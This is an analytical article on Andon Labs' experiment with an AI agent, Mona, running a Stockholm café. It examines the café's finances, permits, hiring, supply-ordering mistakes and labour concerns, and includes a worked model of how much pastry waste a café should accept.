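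Andon Labs signed the lease and gave the premises to its AI agent, Mona, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, lukaspetersson's summary of the company's launch post. The Associated Press reported in May that the company had told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini. It sends the baristas instructions on Slack, and customers can talk to it through a telephone in the café.

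Mona also hired the baristas. The first line of its job advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Luna had left this out of its advertisement in San Francisco. About 30 people applied, some with PhDs, and Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. The Tico Times (2026) reported that he saw the advertisement on 1 April and took it for a joke. The choice was sensible, and the café opened less than three weeks later.

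### Booming, or going out of business

On 12 May, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) described the same few weeks of trading in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

The café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, according to the Associated Press. The sales look good for a new café. COINTURK FINANCE's *AI-Run Café Faces Mixed Outcomes in Stockholm* puts revenue in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about 3,100 a day. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) gives an estimate of 50 to 80 customers a day. Each customer would then have spent 39 to 63 kronor on average, roughly the price of a coffee, so the two figures are at least consistent.

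The Associated Press also reported that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, which helps explain why the balance looks so bad. Landymore relied on that report but blamed needless supplies for the loss of over three-quarters of the budget. The thousands of napkins and rubber gloves probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Neither revenue nor remaining cash shows whether the café made or lost money on an ordinary day, though the revenue could make it look like a success and the remaining cash like a failure.

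In June, a Nextgov/FCW reporter found better evidence on a screen on the café's wall. Mona had started with 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on 15 March, a month before the opening, and had 18,486 left. The balance had dropped by another 715 kronor before lunch that day.

The stake shown on the screen is about a third larger than the budget reported in May, and exchange rates can't explain a gap that large. Andon Labs may have added money. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported spending of about $38,000 and revenue of $9,000 in the months when the café ran on Gemini. The $29,000 shortfall is consistent with the larger stake.

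At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have lasted 26 days. The café was still open in November, with very few customers, so somebody almost certainly paid its bills in the meantime. ynet reported that Andon Labs absorbs the losses. An independent owner with the same starting money would probably have had to close or borrow by the middle of summer.

### Permits, contracts and a missing identity

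Setting up the café required far more contact with authorities and suppliers than the office shop ever had. The table shows who did each task and who reported it.

| Task | What Mona did | What people did | Basis for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lease | Nothing reported | Andon Labs signed it | Andon Labs |
| Food permit | Obtained it | No help reported | Press account, apparently from Andon Labs |
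| Outdoor seating | Applied to the police online | Police sent back the first application | Andon Labs |
| Electricity and internet | Arranged the contracts | No help reported | Press accounts, apparently from Andon Labs |
| Wholesalers | Opened trade accounts | Baristas dealt with wrong orders | Press accounts |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed, chose | Andon Labs was ready to step in over pay | A barista and Andon Labs |
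| Labour inspection | Unknown | Unknown | Andon Labs' co-founder |

Getting the permits and trade accounts goes beyond anything Claudius is reported to have done. It is also more convincing evidence than a simulated negotiation, because the police and the wholesalers had no reason to make things easy for an AI. There are no reports that Mona had help with this, but Andon Labs hasn't published the applications or a log of any assistance, so help can't be ruled out.

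Mona applied to the police for an outdoor-seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which the police returned the sketch for revision and Mona later got the permit. Officials send back poor applications from people too. An agent that can correct and resubmit a form can get through this kind of procedure without being right the first time.

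Many Swedish businesses and authorities identify people through BankID, a digital identity that an AI can't have. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona chose a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with the power company Vattenfall because it didn't ask for BankID, though Mona hadn't looked for the cheapest supplier. A fixed price can be good protection for a small café. But a human director could have signed with any supplier in minutes, so this task was harder for the agent than it would be for a person. An owner could remove the difficulty by signing contracts personally.

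Willison objects that outsiders had to deal with some of Mona's mistakes without having agreed to take part. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. He argues that a human should review any outgoing action that affects other people. Such a review would spare the suppliers, but the café would then no longer test whether an AI can run a business on its own. The café's accounts also leave out costs that suppliers absorb. If a bakery cancels a mistaken order for free, the bakery bears the cost, and it may become less willing to do so if the mistakes continue.

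### Messages at night and a labour inspection

The Tico Times reported that Mona messages the baristas at all hours of the night, forgets their holiday requests and often asks Grzelczak to pay for purchases in advance. He said his pay was good. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told the outlet that the company would have intervened if the pay hadn't been good.

The Associated Press calls messages outside working hours a workplace "no-no" in Sweden but doesn't name a rule they break. Software could easily fix the timing by holding messages until the next shift. Forgetting a barista's holiday is more serious because the barista may have booked a flight. An employee who agrees to the requests for money is lending to a business that was running out of cash.

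Lukas Petersson told Fortune's conference in June that the café had drawn the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities and passed their inspection. Lichtenberg's article doesn't name the authority or say what the inspectors examined. They may have looked at the premises and the employment contracts, which could have been in order even though the manager was sending messages at midnight. It is also unclear whether Mona or someone at Andon Labs prepared for the visit and answered the questions. Swedish law gives the public access to most official documents, so a journalist could ask for the inspection record.

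The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) isn't independent evidence that the café broke the law. The entry is AI-generated, and it states that no direct harm has occurred but then refers to violations of labour rights.

Deciding who is responsible for an agent's mistakes is harder than handling the permit or the inspection. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. This question seldom comes up with a fridge of sealed snacks. At the café, Mona decides when fresh food arrives and how much, but only the baristas can see or smell whether it has gone off.

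### Eggs, napkins and bread

In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The shelf held nine litres of coconut milk, 3,000 gloves and 6,000 napkins, according to the post that Willison quotes.

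The napkin order became the most famous of these mistakes, but it was one of the least harmful. If 50 to 80 customers a day used one napkin each, 6,000 would last 75 to 120 days. Napkins don't spoil, and a café with storage space could reasonably buy a few months' supply at once.

Mona's mistakes with bread did more damage. On some days it ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A café can't make up for a missed bread order later, and it has to get the quantity right every day. The office shop sold packaged snacks and special orders, so it hardly tested this kind of daily ordering.

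Hanna Petersson attributed the ordering problems to Mona's limited context window. She told the Associated Press that the agent forgets it placed old orders once they drop out of that window.

A full context window would explain why an agent buys the same thing twice, but not the eggs or the canned tomatoes. Avoiding the egg mistake required information about what was in the kitchen, not about what Mona had ordered before. The canned tomatoes were a bad solution to a problem that the agent had correctly identified. An agent with a full context window can still avoid duplicate orders if it checks a stock list before buying, as Claudius could in its second phase.

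Some of these weaknesses remained after Andon Labs switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it had done by the June visit. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that the agent now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. Mona hadn't ordered any buns that day, however, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery by a driver who had no key or door code.

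Mona had some human help. Staff bought pastries at a supermarket, ynet reported, and a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby helped with the till and technical problems, though she rarely came in. Mona had bought a cheap cold plate instead of the sandwich fridge that Grzelczak wanted, but it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance once he explained that they went bad before anyone bought them. Taking an experienced barista's advice is good management, but it means the agent's results partly reflect the barista's skill.

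### The café without pastries

By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Nextgov/FCW, 12 November). On many days, Mona's model usage cost at least as much as the café took in. If a purchase still averaged about 50 kronor, ten would bring in 500 kronor, enough to pay a barista for only a few hours.

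Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese retelling, explains why the display case was empty. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much of it went unsold. Only a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball was left, because it keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some saying they would never return.

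Kenh14's dates are inconsistent. It says that Andon Labs handed over the café in June and that the November visit came after five months of operation, but also that Ali had worked there since April. The April opening is well documented, and Nextgov/FCW first visited in June, so Kenh14 probably mistook the date of the first article for the start of the business. The café was nearly seven months old when Tuutti's report appeared.

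Kenh14 links the decision to stop ordering pastries to an upgrade to a newer OpenAI model, but it describes the upgrade as preparation for the winter, and the orders stopped in the summer. If both details are right, an earlier model, most likely GPT-5.5, made the decision and the newer one failed to reverse it.

### How much waste a café should accept

Kenh14 calls Mona's reasoning mathematically correct but wrong as business. The mathematics doesn't support it either. In an invented example, a bun costs the café 10 kronor and sells for 30. The café loses 10 kronor on each bun it throws away and misses 20 kronor of profit each time a customer wants a bun and finds none. Customers want two, four, six, eight or ten buns a day, each equally often.

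| Buns ordered | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 kr |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 40 kr |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 68 kr |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 84 kr |
| 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 88 kr |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 80 kr |

The best order is eight buns, although the café then throws away 30% of them. Ordering none would avoid waste but earn no profit. An owner who refused to waste any buns should still order two, because at least two always sell.

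A customer who finds no bun may also leave without buying coffee. If c is the cost of a bun, p its price, k the profit on the coffee that would be lost and P the chance that one more bun sells, then ordering it pays when

P × (p + k) > c

Without the coffee, an extra bun is worth ordering only if P, the chance that it sells, is above 10/30, or 33%. If the café also loses 30 kronor of coffee profit for each bun it is short, the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17%. The tenth bun sells on one day in five, so the café should now order ten, and it will throw away an average of four a day.

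Stopping can still be right. If the bakery refused to deliver fewer than 20 buns, they would cost 200 kronor and bring in an average of 180, so the café would lose 20 kronor a day. It would do better without buns, unless dropping them also reduced coffee sales. Nobody has reported the bakery's terms or how many pastries the café was throwing away. Even then, an agent would have other options, such as finding a smaller supplier or ordering only on busy days.

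Mona may have gone wrong because its records showed the cost of discarded buns but not the customers who walked out. Once the café stops selling buns, its sales data can't show whether anyone wants them, and if fewer people come in as a result, fresh food will seem even less worth ordering. Claudius rarely had this problem because employees told it on Slack what they wanted. The café's baristas could count the people who ask for food and leave, and send Mona the total every evening.

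### Spring and autumn aren't a fair comparison

The drop from at least 50 customers a day to fewer than ten purchases suggests that the café got worse, but it doesn't show why. The pastries disappeared, the weather changed, the news coverage that had drawn curious visitors faded, and Andon Labs changed the model more than once. Part of the drop may also come from comparing customers with purchases, since one purchase can serve several customers. Ali's account makes the empty display case a likely cause, but it doesn't show how many people would have come in November if the café had still sold buns.

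The figures can't show whether Gemini ran the café better than OpenAI's models, because Gemini had to pay for the setup when the café was new, while its successors took over the supplies, the contracts and any reputation it had built. The Associated Press reported that Andon Labs calls the café a "controlled experiment", but, as in San Francisco, there is no human-run equivalent to compare it with.

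Pastry ordering is easier to test than the café's overall profit. Ali or Grzelczak could order the bread and buns in alternate weeks, with Mona ordering in the others and everything else unchanged. After a few months, sales, waste and the number of people who left without buying would show whether an experienced barista orders better than Mona. Ordering has to restart gradually, though, because customers who gave up on the café in the summer won't know the buns are back.
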